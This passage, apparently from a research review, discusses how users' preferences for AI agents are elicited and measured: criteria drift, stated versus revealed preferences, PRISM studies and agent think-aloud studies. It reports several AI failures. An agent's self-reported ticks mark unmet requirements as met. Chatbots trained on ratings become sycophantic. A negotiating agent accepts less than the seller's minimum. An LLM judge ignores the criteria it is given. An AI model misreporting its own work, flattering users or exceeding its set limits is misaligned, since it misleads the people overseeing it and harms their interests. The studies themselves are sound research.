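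Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, named this problem criteria drift. They asked nine practitioners to build automatic checks for a model that picked out well-known people and things from tweets and described each in a sentence. The researchers' tool, EvalGen, suggested criteria, collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades, and selected the checks that agreed best with the grades. As people graded more outputs, they added criteria and reinterpreted the ones they had, and some changed earlier grades. One of the two people who graded before choosing any criteria said they had found rules that weren't in the model's instructions. Another, who had chosen criteria before grading, thought the tool should make everyone look at twenty examples first.

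The participants disagreed about whether the finished checks matched their grades, with ratings from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale. They were thinking aloud, and giving reasons can change a preference, so the session may have caused some of the drift. Nine people using one tool are also too few to show how common the drift is. Still, their experience fits the casino results and is a practical reason not to treat the first list of criteria as final.

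More recent tools start from the outputs. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) describes one of them, Attune, in which users compare outputs that deserve the same score with outputs that deserve different ones, and build scoring rules from what they notice. The paper also points out that the rules have to produce a score for every case, including cases where two criteria conflict, so finding good criteria isn't enough. A traveller might discover that they care about both short layovers and morning arrivals without deciding which matters more.

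An automated judge may then ignore the criterion it is given. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 medical conversations by reversing the meaning of the written criteria and leaving the responses unchanged. A judge that followed the criteria would have reversed its verdict each time. The actual judge did so in only 16.8 percent of cases for responses from one model and 32.2 percent for responses from another. A small, old model wrote the reversed criteria and may have got some wrong, although the researchers checked a selection by hand. Even so, a developer who has recorded a user's standard should try reversing it to see whether the judge's verdict changes.

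### Rating the same thing twice

Criteria drift happens during an hour or so of grading. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) studied a longer period in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven research ideas in each of two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round had a different set of six ideas from an AI system, plus the same human idea. The participants had not been told to expect the repeat.

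Ratings of the repeated idea had a reliability of 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Classical test theory limits a single rating's correlation with any later outcome to the square root of its reliability, here about 0.77. For any one person, a change of less than 4.4 points on the ten-point scale could easily have been noise. Yet Zhang and colleagues found no significant change in how much weight the researchers as a group gave to originality, clarity and six other qualities. The researchers seem to have been more consistent about how much each quality mattered than about what score to give, although individual changes could have cancelled out.

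Between rounds, Zhang and colleagues fitted an automated evaluator to the first set of ratings and let it pick the AI ideas for the second. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher, which looks like progress. But the repeated idea had also gone up, by 0.44 points, without changing at all. They therefore subtracted one from the other:

corrected gain = change for AI ideas − change for the repeated idea = 0.29 − 0.44 = −0.15

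The evidence does not firmly support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that fitting the system to one set of ratings brought only a passing gain. The rise in ratings for the repeated idea was not statistically significant, and the interval around the corrected gain runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so a modest real improvement is possible. The method is still worth copying, because a developer who shows users the same itinerary before and after changing an agent can tell whether the agent improved or the users became more generous.

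People can also agree on a score while applying different standards. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated chatbot answers over three rounds sometimes gave identical scores for different reasons. They also relied on surface features such as length and the number of references, and merged separate criteria into a few overall impressions. If two travellers both give a flight three stars, one because of the layover and the other because of the airline, their average rating won't help an agent choose a flight for either of them.

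### Judging an agent's finished work

The people in these studies were grading text, but users of an agent may also change their minds about the task while the agent is doing it. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, saw this in the first of three small studies, each with twelve employees of a large technology company. Participants gave tasks to Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Several changed the goal once they saw partial or complete results, for example by adding dishes to a pizza order after seeing the menu or by asking for a different format.

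Other participants had not realised there was a choice to make. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ticket prices varied by day, and of the three people who noticed, one wanted the agent to use the average price, one the highest price and one only weekend prices. Only two people noticed that the agent had also assumed the family lived outside Washington State. None of them could have put these preferences in the original request without knowing how the aquarium set its prices.

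Some standards loosened instead. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided that five was "probably good enough." That may have been sensible for a trivial task, but an analyst who turned it into a rule would tell the next agent that incomplete lists are acceptable.

In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three ways of summarising what the agent had done. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. Participants caught 39 percent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 percent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the displays may not account for the whole difference, but the result led the researchers to build their final interface around the list. The interface marked each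 requirement with a green tick if the agent had met it, a question mark if the agent couldn't confirm it, and a red cross if the agent had violated it.

Twelve new participants used this interface for four tasks and a standard log for another four. Half of the answers in each set were wrong.

| Measure | Standard log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average confidence (1–7) | 4.17 | 4.60 |
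| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

The small gain in accuracy was two more correct judgments out of 48. The reported averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the whole gain came from rejecting two fewer right answers. The new interface therefore helped people find errors faster but didn't help them find more, and it made them more confident about the ones they missed.

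The study is too small to show how large the effect on confidence is. For wrongly accepted answers, the interval runs from almost nothing to very large. The ticks are a plausible cause, because the researchers based them on the agent's own account, so the interface showed a tick even when the agent wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement. A traveller who reads "✓ comfortable connection" may write a glowing critique of the Frankfurt flight that mostly repeats the agent's assessment of its own work.

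These tasks had fixed answers, so the final study could not measure changing standards, but it does show that a critic's confidence is a poor guide to whether a critique is right. The list of the agent's assumptions may be more useful for eliciting preferences than for catching mistakes. Three participants disagreed with some of the assumptions and would have changed them if the task had been their own. A line such as "I assumed you would accept an overnight layover" could prompt a traveller who has never thought about it to decide whether they would.

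### Private notes during a chat

Users can also write down their reactions while they work. In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) collected the largest set of such reactions so far. They recruited 1,058 people online and gave each of them two ten-minute sessions with one of 20 language models, for help with everyday tasks they chose themselves. Participants could add a note to each message they sent, explaining why they sent it, and to each reply, explaining where and why they were satisfied or dissatisfied. The models were not shown the notes. Participants wrote 10,174 notes on 2,155 conversations, and most notes were only a few words long.

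In one conversation, a user asked for help preparing for a trip. Their notes show that they had little experience of travelling abroad and were anxious about it. The model replied with a standard checklist, which the user privately found generic because it ignored the conference they were attending. In their next message, they mentioned none of this and just asked for a structured breakdown.

Users' messages typically did not fully convey their thoughts. An automated judge rated how well each message conveyed the thoughts behind it, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully). Messages averaged 3.22 for the user's reasons and 2.00 for their reaction to the previous reply. Three leading models also did poorly at guessing the users' notes from the conversation, averaging 2.93 for reasons and 2.54 for reactions. Most reactions (72 percent) were plain approval. The rest mainly concerned missing or irrelevant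 content (12 percent), presentation (6 percent) and length or level of detail (6 percent). Users usually carried on with the task whatever they thought of a reply, so a developer can't take a continuing conversation as a sign of satisfaction.

Jin and colleagues then tested whether the notes were useful:

| Measure | Conversation only | With private notes |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the predicted next message to the real one (0–100) | 21.6 | 30.6 |
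| Cases of dissatisfaction found | 450 | 1,000 |
| Wins on Arena-Hard after training | 44.0% | 47.9% |

In the prediction test, three models predicted the user's next message with and without the notes. All three did better with the notes, though a score of 30.6 is still low on the judge's scale, where 25 means a vague connection and 50 a partial match. Jin and colleagues used only examples whose notes another model had rated as informative, so ordinary notes would probably help less. Participants could add notes at any time, even after the ten minutes were up, so some may have written a reaction after sending the message that the models had to predict. Every note has a timestamp, so someone could rerun the test using only notes written before that message.

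For the training test, a large model rewrote the replies that had disappointed users, guided by either the notes or the user's next message. Jin and colleagues trained a small model to prefer the rewrites, then tested it on Arena-Hard, which measures how well models follow instructions by having an AI judge compare their answers. The small model won 24.6 percent of comparisons before training, 44.0 percent after training on message-based rewrites, and 47.9 percent after training on note-based ones.

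The note-based version was trained on 1,000 examples and the message-based version on 450, so it's unclear whether the notes were better or just more numerous. The number of examples can't be the only factor, because 1,000 message-based examples from WildChat, an older collection of conversations, produced only 41.8 percent. A fair test would train on 450 examples of each kind from the same conversations and have the people who wrote the notes say whether they preferred the new replies, since Arena-Hard measures how a model handles other people's requests.

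A larger limitation is that everyone was asked to write notes, so nobody knows how the same people would have behaved without them. Participants were told in the instructions that the researchers would evaluate the quality of their notes, which may have encouraged them to find faults. Someone who has just complained in private may also feel less need to complain to the model, which would have widened the difference between 1,000 and 450. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that people may adopt tidier intentions or stronger preferences because these are easier to write down, and they describe the notes as thoughts "as reported", not as they occurred.

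The participants also used chatbots and could read each reply as it arrived, whereas users never see much of what a delegated agent does. To find out whether private notes help with agents, a developer could randomly assign some travellers to write notes during a booking and others not to. The developer could then compare what the two groups ask the agent to change and which flights they choose a month later.

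### Is a shifting standard error or learning?

When a user's standard changes during judging, a developer has to decide which version to give the agent. If the change is an error, the early version may be as good as the late one, and an average of the two may be better than either. If the user has learned something, the early version is out of date.

The best evidence for error is that people change their judgments when nothing else has changed. The Duke researchers gave the same idea different scores a few weeks apart, and the gamblers reversed their preferences when asked for a price instead of a choice. People who grade a long series of outputs also get tired or grow used to mediocre work. A participant who settles for five recipes out of six may have learned that the last one doesn't matter, or may just want to finish.

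Standards may change during judging because people learn. In the aquarium example, someone who finds out that prices vary by day has a good reason to revise the request, and it would be unreasonable to hold them to what they asked for before they knew. Experience also seems to make preferences more stable. *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) tested this with unpleasant noises, because students were unlikely to have existing preferences among them. The noises differed in loudness, length and how much the students earned for listening. Some students read descriptions of the noises, some also heard them, and some had to choose between pairs. Preferences became stable fastest among students who faced hard choices, in which a noise that was better in one respect was worse in another. Slovic likewise reports that preference reversals disappeared in experimental markets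 where people made repeated decisions, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency.

However, a stable standard may not reflect what the user wants. The student who priced the near-certain bet at 400 points three times in a row still made choices that contradicted his prices. A user could also become attached to a standard that the first few examples happened to suggest.

A developer can ask what the user learned between the two judgments. If the traveller relaxes a four-hour limit on layovers after discovering that every shorter connection costs $200 more, the new limit is probably the better guide. If the limit changed while the traveller was looking at similar flights, the developer should treat the change as noise until there is evidence otherwise. To check, the developer can mix a few early itineraries back in at the end, without showing the original grades. A traveller who has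 learned something should apply the new limit to those as well, and be able to name the fact that changed their mind.

With more users, a developer could show everyone the same twenty itineraries, but in reverse order for half the users. If both groups start out strict and end up accepting layovers of about six hours, they have probably learned what flights to Lisbon cost. If the people who saw the expensive flights first end up accepting nine-hour layovers and the others only four-hour ones, the order largely determined the limit, and the agent shouldn't treat either number as what travellers want.

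## The gap between stated and enacted preferences

A traveller's standards can become stable and still not match their choices. Suppose the traveller tells an interviewer that price matters most, then keeps picking the $455 flight with the short connection over cheaper ones. Price is their stated preference, which is what they say matters to them. The short connection is their enacted preference, which is what their choices or ratings of concrete cases show they favour. Economists call enacted preference "revealed preference", a term that assumes people choose what they really want.

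Users' stated preferences sometimes differ from their choices. Whether a developer should then rely on the choices alone depends on what caused the difference and how well the choices reflect what users want.

### Measuring the gap

Researchers ask people how much each feature matters to them, estimate from a set of their choices how much each feature affected those choices, and compare the two. Say the traveller gives 70 out of 100 points to price and the other 30 to layover. A researcher then shows them 36 pairs of flights. In 18 pairs, the layovers are equal and one flight is $50 cheaper, and the traveller picks the cheaper flight 12 times. In the other 18, the fares are equal and one layover is four hours shorter, and the traveller picks the flight with the shorter layover 16 times.

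The Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to analyse such data, gives each option a strength and assumes that

probability of choosing A over B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

The traveller chose the cheaper flight by 12 to 6, so saving $50 doubles the odds of them choosing a flight. They chose the shorter layover by 16 to 2, so saving four hours multiplies the odds by eight. Taking logarithms turns these multipliers into effects that can be added, 0.69 for the money and 2.08 for the time. The second is three times the first, so the recovered weights are 25 for price and 75 for layover, almost the reverse of what the traveller said. Under this model, if one flight is $50 cheaper but has a layover four hours longer, the odds of the traveller taking it are 2 to 8, or one time in five. When flights differ in many ways at once, a regression can recover the weights.

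The recovered weights depend on how much the options in the test differed, so they don't by themselves show that the traveller doesn't know their own mind. If the fares had been $200 apart, and every dollar counted equally, the effect of price would have been four times as large (2.77), and the weights would have been 57 for price and 43 for layover. The traveller may have been thinking of fares that vary by hundreds of dollars when they gave price 70 points.

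Poor self-knowledge is therefore only one of several explanations for a gap:

| Explanation | In the flight case | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor self-knowledge | The traveller wrongly believes that price drives their choices | See whether the gap remains after ruling out the other three |
| Mismatched measures | "Price" meant hundreds of dollars to the traveller and $50 to the researcher | Ask about differences of the same size as those in the choices |
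| Context | Price matters on holidays and layovers matter on work trips | Estimate the weights separately for each kind of trip |
| Noise | 36 choices are too few, and some were careless | Repeat the choices and see whether the weights come out the same |

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) give a similar list of explanations in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* and point out that researchers rarely tell them apart. They also cite several decades of work in which people's reported weights only partly matched their recovered ones, and how closely they matched depended on how researchers measured it.

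Some preferences may also be hard to put into words. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, gathered 317 million real judgments of texts, such as votes for stories and prizes for academic papers. They compared a model that learned from the texts with one limited to criteria that can be written down. Written criteria captured at least 85 percent of the shared preference in coding, mathematics, law and journalism, but possibly as little as 61 percent in creative writing and peer review. The judgments came from crowds, editors and juries, so the results give only a hint of how well one user could describe their own preferences.

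### Which emails people want drafted

*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) makes the boldest recent claim about the gap. Its 50 participants, who all handled email at work, imagined being a project manager at a large technology company. A language model had written 16 short scenarios, one for each combination of four features: urgent or not, high or low effort to compose, important or less important sender, and routine or novel request. For each of 15 pairs of scenarios, participants picked the email they would rather have an AI draft and gave a reason. At the end, they ranked the four features by importance.

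Effort was the only feature that clearly mattered across the 750 choices. Its correlation with the scenarios' Bradley-Terry strengths was 0.60, while urgency's was practically zero. Yet urgency received the best average rank, 2.06, where 1 is most important.

Lai and colleagues then turned each set of weights into a rule for predicting the choices:

| Source of the weights | Urgency | Effort | Sender | Routine or novel | Choices predicted |
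|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' rankings | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 57.7% |
| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
| Participants' choices | 0% | 55% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 61.3% |

The researchers call the result a "complete preference inversion" and advise developers to learn from what users do instead of asking them to fill in a settings page.

Participants ranked effort a close second out of four, with an average rank of 2.18, so the rankings don't show an inversion. If just three of the 50 had ranked effort one place higher and urgency one place lower, the averages would have been equal. The rule based on the rankings gives urgency 40 percent and effort 30 percent, which turns a near-tie into a substantial difference.

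The comparison also favours the rule based on choices, because a rule more easily predicts the choices it was fitted to. The choice-based rule's weights are proportional to correlations that Lai and colleagues calculated from the same 750 choices, and they describe no separate test set. They did test their machine-learning models on choices held back from training. Logistic regression, the model most like a weighted rule, got 58.0 percent right, 0.3 points better than the rankings and slightly worse than equal weights. The best model, a random forest, got 60.5 percent. The advantage of learning from behaviour over using the rankings was therefore probably between 0.3 and 2.8 points. Even the published gap of 3.6 points amounts to 27 choices out of 750.

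The wording of the questions may account for some of the remaining gap. While comparing emails, participants said which one they would want an AI to draft. The ranking question in the final survey asked only what makes an email "worth drafting", although other questions in the survey were about using AI for email. Urgency is a sensible answer to the ranking question, but it is less relevant to whether an AI could help, because several of the urgent scenarios needed hardly any writing. In one, a colleague about to join a call needs a copy of yesterday's slides.

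An average effect of zero may also result from opposite effects cancelling out. Participants seemed to like AI help with urgent emails when the request was routine and to avoid it when the request was novel, although this pattern was not statistically significant. Someone who says urgency matters to them could be right even if it makes them more likely to use AI in some cases and less likely in others.

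As a second piece of evidence, Lai and colleagues report that people mentioned urgency in 20.3 percent of the reasons they gave at the time and in 66 percent of their reflections afterwards. They suggest that people reconstructed their reasons from memory and exaggerated the role of deadlines. But each immediate reason concerned one pair of emails and contained 1.03 themes on average, while each reflection covered all fifteen pairs and contained 2.82. Someone who mentioned urgency in three of their fifteen immediate reasons, or 20 percent, would be right to mention it in their reflection too. As a share of all the themes people raised, urgency rose only from about 20 to 23 percent.

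The same problem affects the claim that people later played down effort. Effort appeared in 32 percent of reflections, but the researchers counted the complexity of the content (26 percent) and the length of the email (18 percent) as separate themes, although both are reasons an email takes effort to write.

The results still support the more modest conclusion that effort influenced these choices more than urgency did, although people didn't rank it higher. A developer of an email assistant could use that finding, but it is much weaker support for the idea that asking people misleads developers, especially since giving all four features the same weight did about as well as anything else.

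### What people reward in a chatbot's answers

Chen and colleagues had far more data and designed their analysis to separate the explanations. They used PRISM, a public dataset from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). In late 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries filled in a survey about what they wanted from AI, then talked to chatbots about topics of their choice. Up to four models answered each person's opening message, and the person rated every answer. Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 of these ratings from 1,396 people.

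Survey participants rated the importance of seven qualities, such as factuality, safety, creativity and helpfulness, from 0 to 100. Most rated nearly all of them highly. Helpfulness averaged 90, factuality 89 and fluency 87, and 33 people gave all seven the same score. An agent can't use a specification that lists every quality as very important to choose between two that conflict, so Chen and colleagues looked at which qualities each person rated above their own average.

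They then asked whether people who cared more about a quality also rewarded it more in their ratings. The answer depended on how they measured the quality:

| Measure of the quality | Extra rating points for people who prioritised it |
|---|---|
| One feature of the text, chosen to match the survey question | 0.00 |
| A mix of twelve text features, weighted to match people's perceptions | 0.33 |
| Other people's perceptions of the model that wrote the answer | 0.85 |

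These figures are averages over the seven qualities, for a difference of one standard deviation in both the priority and the measure. For "factual and informative", the text feature was how many numbers and capitalised words an answer had per hundred words. People who prized factuality didn't give higher ratings to answers with more of these, but they did give higher ratings to answers from models that other participants found factual, without knowing which model had written which answer.

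Chen and colleagues tested whether people who prize any quality simply prefer good models. They paired each priority with the wrong quality, such as a concern for safety with other people's perceptions of creativity. The effect disappeared (−0.06, compared with 0.93 for the correct pairs in the same kind of analysis), so people's stated priorities did carry some specific information about what they would reward. A researcher who had used only the first measure would have reported that people had no knowledge of their own preferences.

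The effect is still much smaller than that of length, which the survey did not cover. Among answers to the same message, one standard deviation of extra length went with a score 5.6 points higher out of 100. Lists and headings went with a score 1.9 points higher, and refusals or disclaimers with one 2.1 points lower. People also found longer answers more factual. So a user who says "I chose this one because it was informative" may be describing their impression accurately without knowing that the answer's length helped create it, much as Nisbett and Wilson would expect. An analyst who writes "be informative" in the specification has recorded the impression but left out part of its cause. However, the models in PRISM had been told to keep answers under 50 words, so people's preference for longer answers may not extend to answers of several pages.

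Specific requests were more informative than general priorities. Some people left comments after a conversation asking for shorter or longer answers. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. Their relative priorities among the seven qualities added no detectable information about the weight they gave length. The software that searched the comments found only about a fifth of the requests, and people who comment on length may care about it unusually strongly. Even so, the result suggests that "Tell me how long you want the answer to be" is a better question than "How important is conciseness?" The traveller's "convenience" is a similarly general priority, which could mean a short layover, a late departure or an airport close to home.

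People also favored longer answers more strongly when they had written a long message themselves, and more strongly still when the topic was controversial. So a single number for how much someone likes long answers, whether from a survey or from their ratings, will be wrong much of the time.

### How many choices it takes

If stated preferences say so little, one might expect a person's past ratings to do better. In PRISM they did not. Chen and colleagues built a model of what people like in general, which correctly ordered 65.8 percent of pairs of answers it had not seen. They then added different kinds of information about the individual:

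| Information added | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Stated priorities, linked to text features | −0.23 |
| Stated priorities, linked to others' perceptions | +0.02 |
| Weights learned from the person's other ratings | −0.02 |
| The person's written comments on other conversations | +0.13 |
| None, but a better general model | +1.11 |

Watching people was no better than asking them, and both helped less than improving the general model. Among the personal sources, only written comments produced a gain distinguishable from zero, and with a dozen comparisons, that gain could be due to chance.

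Noise seems to be the main reason. People had a median of six conversations each. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights separately from two random halves of their conversations, the two sets of estimates correlated at an average of 0.02, which implies a reliability of about 0.04 for the full history. In classical test theory, a measure's expected correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of its reliability, so no self-report could be expected to correlate with those weights at more than about 0.2, even if people knew their own preferences perfectly. People did differ in lasting ways, especially in how much they liked length, but six conversations were too few to measure each person's preferences.

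Behaviour becomes much more useful with more choices per person. For *LiteraryTaste* (2025), Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues asked 60 readers to choose the short literary passage they preferred in each of 100 pairs. A model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted the rest with 75.8 percent accuracy, and 15 choices were enough for about 70 percent. The readers had also answered 34 survey questions about their reading habits and tastes, but adding those answers didn't necessarily improve the predictions.

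But the survey was poorly suited to the passages. It asked about hours spent reading, favourite genres, and the importance of features such as a gripping plot and rich characters. The passages were only 150 words long, which left little room for a plot. Someone who reads for the plot could have answered every question truthfully and still given the model no useful information. A fairer survey would have asked about sentence length, description or dialogue.

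Stated preferences do seem to last. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) resurveyed 530 of the original PRISM participants after two years, during which the share using chatbots daily had risen from 5 to 32 percent. When shown what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92 percent agreed that it still reflected their preferences. However, agreeing with their own words is easier than writing the same thing again from scratch, and just under half edited their statements when given the chance.

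The returning participants then compared four versions of a chatbot without knowing which was which. Developers had trained one on everybody's 2023 ratings and another on the same ratings with an adjustment for each person. The third was a generic model, and the fourth was a generic model whose instructions included a written description of the user. If people picked at random, they would choose each version 25 percent of the time.

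| Version | Chosen after one answer |
|---|---|
| Trained on ratings, adjusted for the individual | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% |
| Generic | 22.0% |
| Given a written description of the user | 17.7% |

Chatbots given a written description of the user did worse overall than the generic model. Half of the descriptions contained only demographic facts such as age and employment, and chatbots with those descriptions had an average rating of 52 out of 100. Chatbots with a profile that drew on the person's own statements and past ratings averaged 59, about the same as the generic model. The chatbots with descriptions also wrote the shortest answers, and once Kirk and colleagues allowed for length, the difference in how often people chose them was no longer statistically significant. The result shows that a written profile didn't help this model, but it isn't good evidence that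 the profiles were wrong.

The number of choices needed matters a great deal to a developer improving a travel agent, because a user who books two trips a year will take a long time to make 15 real choices. Until then, the developer could ask the user to choose between invented itineraries, or rely on what most travellers like and on any specific requests the user has made.

### Willingness to delegate and actual use

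The studies of emails and chatbots concern the details of a task, but a similar gap may exist over whether to use an agent at all. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI, covering 45 tasks in nine areas of life. People were more willing to hand over travel and communication than anything to do with their health. Many wanted the agent to do most of the work while they kept the final say.

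Surveys of the general public show more reluctance. In October 2026 the market research firm Conjointly asked 1,442 Australians about personal AI agents, and 26 percent said they would consider using one (Laguilles, 2026, *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds*). In the United States, the figure was 32 percent. Of the Australians, only 8 percent would let an agent book flights or holidays without approval, and 7 percent would let it make a purchase.

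Actual use appears to be several orders of magnitude lower. *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Uber handled 320 million rides and food deliveries in the week of Halloween 2026, and that outside AI agents booked four of the rides and 500 of the deliveries, or fewer than two in a million. The delivery company DoorDash had received "maybe several hundred orders" from agents in total. Airbnb, which takes nearly half a million bookings a day, described the number that came through agents as immaterial.

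This does not prove that people misreport their willingness. People who would consider using an agent may not plan to use one this week, and two of the best-known consumer agents, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, had launched only in September. Uber's chief executive gave a simpler explanation, which is that half of customers order a ride in 50 seconds or less, so an agent can save them very little time. Airbnb's chief executive says that 80 percent of travellers like researching their trips, so they may not want an agent to do it for them. Osmonbekov quotes others who blame a lack of trust, particularly over payment details. The executives are not neutral, since their companies are building AI tools of their own.

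The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, in *AI 打车，拿到“大结果”了吗？* (2026), notes that Uber counted completed trips that began with another company's assistant. Uber did not report how often people asked an agent for a ride and then gave up. Some assistants also send the user back to Uber's own app to book and pay. Someone who tried to delegate a ride but was stopped by a login screen would look the same in Uber's figures as someone who didn't want to delegate.

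So low use reflects the state of today's agents as well as what people want. A survey can't predict how many people will use a product whose speed, price and reliability they have to imagine. But Wheeler and colleagues' finding that people want to keep the final say could still be a good guide to how an agent should behave once someone uses it. To test that, a developer could let new users choose between approving each booking and letting the agent go ahead, and see whether they choose what they said they wanted in the survey.

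### When choices are a poor guide

All of these comparisons treat choices or ratings as the standard and measure how well people's words match them. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict the next choice, but less so if it is to build an agent that people will be glad to have used.

Users' preferences look different depending on which behaviour is measured. Kirk and colleagues recorded which of four chatbots each person rated highest, would pay most for, wrote to first and wrote to most. The chatbot a person rated highest was also the one they would pay most for 72 percent of the time. But these deliberate judgments matched the chatbot they wrote to first or most only about 30 to 39 percent of the time, not far above the 25 percent expected by chance. Lai and colleagues recommend learning from signals such as which suggestions users accept and how long they hesitate. A developer who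 does this should first check that the signals agree with what the same users pick when asked to choose.

People may also reward things that are bad for them. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, people gave higher ratings to answers that flattered them or agreed with them too readily, even after the researchers controlled for answer length. Training the chatbots on people's ratings made them more sycophantic. An agent trained the same way might flatter the traveller by calling Frankfurt an excellent choice.

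*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg et al., 2022) presents a theoretical model in which a person has two sets of preferences, one impulsive and one that takes the longer view. On a video site, the impulsive preferences may keep someone watching after the other set would have led them to stop. Even a company that wants to please its users can't tell from the length of a session whether someone enjoyed it or will regret it. If the company assumes they enjoyed it, it will make the site harder to leave.

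Social media offers evidence of this. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the posts that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm chose for people with the most recent posts from the accounts they followed. The algorithm showed people more angry and partisan political posts, and people did not prefer the political posts it picked. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted to see made the feed less hostile. But following stated preferences is not necessarily good for people either, because this ranking also tended to show them more posts from their own political side.

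This gap can also appear outside endless feeds, for example when an AI agent books travel. Suppose a traveller keeps booking six a.m. flights because they are $40 cheaper, hates every one of them, and tells the agent, "Stop letting me do this." An agent that learns only from bookings will find another six a.m. flight. Here the stated preference is the better guide, and the traveller stated it because they know what they tend to choose.

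People can also choose carefully and still be wrong about what they will enjoy. Psychologists call predicting one's own feelings affective forecasting. Elizabeth Dunn, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert studied students who were about to be randomly assigned to university halls of residence. The students expected to be much happier in the popular halls than in the unpopular ones, but a year later, students in both kinds of hall were about equally happy. In their predictions, they had focused on the biggest differences between the halls, such as the buildings and location, and paid less attention to the people they would live with, who turned out to matter more.

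Showing two itineraries side by side draws attention to whatever differs between them, which is a problem for a method that relies on pairs of options. A traveller may pay $45 to arrive forty minutes earlier and never notice the time saved. The choice would still predict their next choice, because the next pair of itineraries will direct their attention the same way. A rating after the trip would better test whether the money was well spent, though outcome bias can distort that too.

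Gilbert and Jane Ebert found another mistake of this kind. Photography students made two prints and kept one. Some had to make a final decision at once, while others could swap their print over the next few days. Those who could change their minds liked their prints less. People didn't foresee this, and most preferred to have the option. If bookings are similar, a traveller who always pays extra for a refundable hotel may spend weeks wondering whether another hotel would have been better. An agent still shouldn't take the option away, because a refundable room is also useful when plans change.

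Another reason to keep asking people what they want is that they prefer to be asked. Kirk and colleagues asked participants how acceptable they found different ways of tailoring an AI to them. Methods that rely on what people deliberately tell the system, such as stated preferences and ratings, averaged 74 out of 100, compared with 52 for methods that infer preferences from things like chat history or personality.

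A developer who finds a gap can therefore show it to the user before deciding whether to trust the stated preference or the enacted one. Lai and colleagues suggest something similar, mainly so that users can see how the system reached its decisions. The agent might tell the traveller, "You said price matters most, but on your last eight trips you paid more for a shorter layover. Which should I go by?" The traveller might reply that an employer paid for those trips, which would explain the whole gap, or that they hadn't noticed the pattern and would like to continue it. The agent has to describe the pattern accurately, because the experiments on choice blindness suggest that many people would accept a false account of their past choices and then give reasons for it.

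## What think-aloud studies of AI agents have found

Much of the evidence so far comes from people who were choosing posters, weighing gambles or rating chatbot answers. Other researchers have watched people hand tasks to agents, or asked them about agents they had used. Most of these studies involve ten to thirty people who each took part in one short session, and in some the agent was imaginary or was a researcher pretending to be one. The studies have found many things that users dislike, and they largely agree that people want an agent to ask before it does something it can't undo. They are much weaker evidence of how many users feel this way, or of whether a user who got everything they asked for would be satisfied a month later.

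### Imaginary and staged agents

For *Designing for Human-Agent Alignment*, Goyal, Chang and Terry (2024) asked ten people at an American technology company to imagine that an agent was selling a used camera for them. The researchers had already made language models haggle over the camera more than thirty times and sorted the failures into six kinds. In a 45-minute session, participants read a transcript of each kind and thought aloud about what the agent should have done.

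In one transcript, the agent accepted slightly less than the seller's minimum price. One participant called this "breaking the rules and unacceptable", while another was satisfied because negotiations need some flexibility. Participants also disagreed about whether the agent should tell buyers that it was an agent. All ten said it was hard to anticipate every situation in which an agent might need a rule.

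The study's design made complaints almost certain, because every transcript showed a failure and the researchers had recruited people who'd had a disappointing online sale or purchase. All ten participants noticed how badly the agent negotiated, and the researchers reminded them that this was part of the study. The sessions show that people want different rules for the same sale, but they don't show how sellers would feel about an agent that usually does well.

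*Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a Wizard of Oz study, in which a researcher secretly played the agent. Twenty employees of Apple, where the researchers also worked, typed requests into a chat window while a researcher in another room moved the mouse on a holiday rental site or in an online shop. The researchers had planned the agent's mistakes. When a participant asked for a trip to Springfield, the agent had several Springfields to choose from. Later it got stuck in a loop looking for waterfront homes, and then it selected the wrong dates. The renters also had the agent pay for a reservation, while the shoppers asked about a warranty and saw it open a chat with customer service. Participants could press a button to interrupt the agent, and learned only at the end that it was a person.

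Staging an agent lets researchers show everyone the same mistake at the same point, without anyone losing money, and try out an agent that no one has built yet. But a person playing an agent understands what the user meant as a person would, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that problems such as delays and the errors of real models may not show up. They also encouraged participants to think aloud about the interaction rather than the underlying model's performance, which probably matters a great deal to satisfaction. The participants worked for the company running the study, so some may have held back criticism to be polite.

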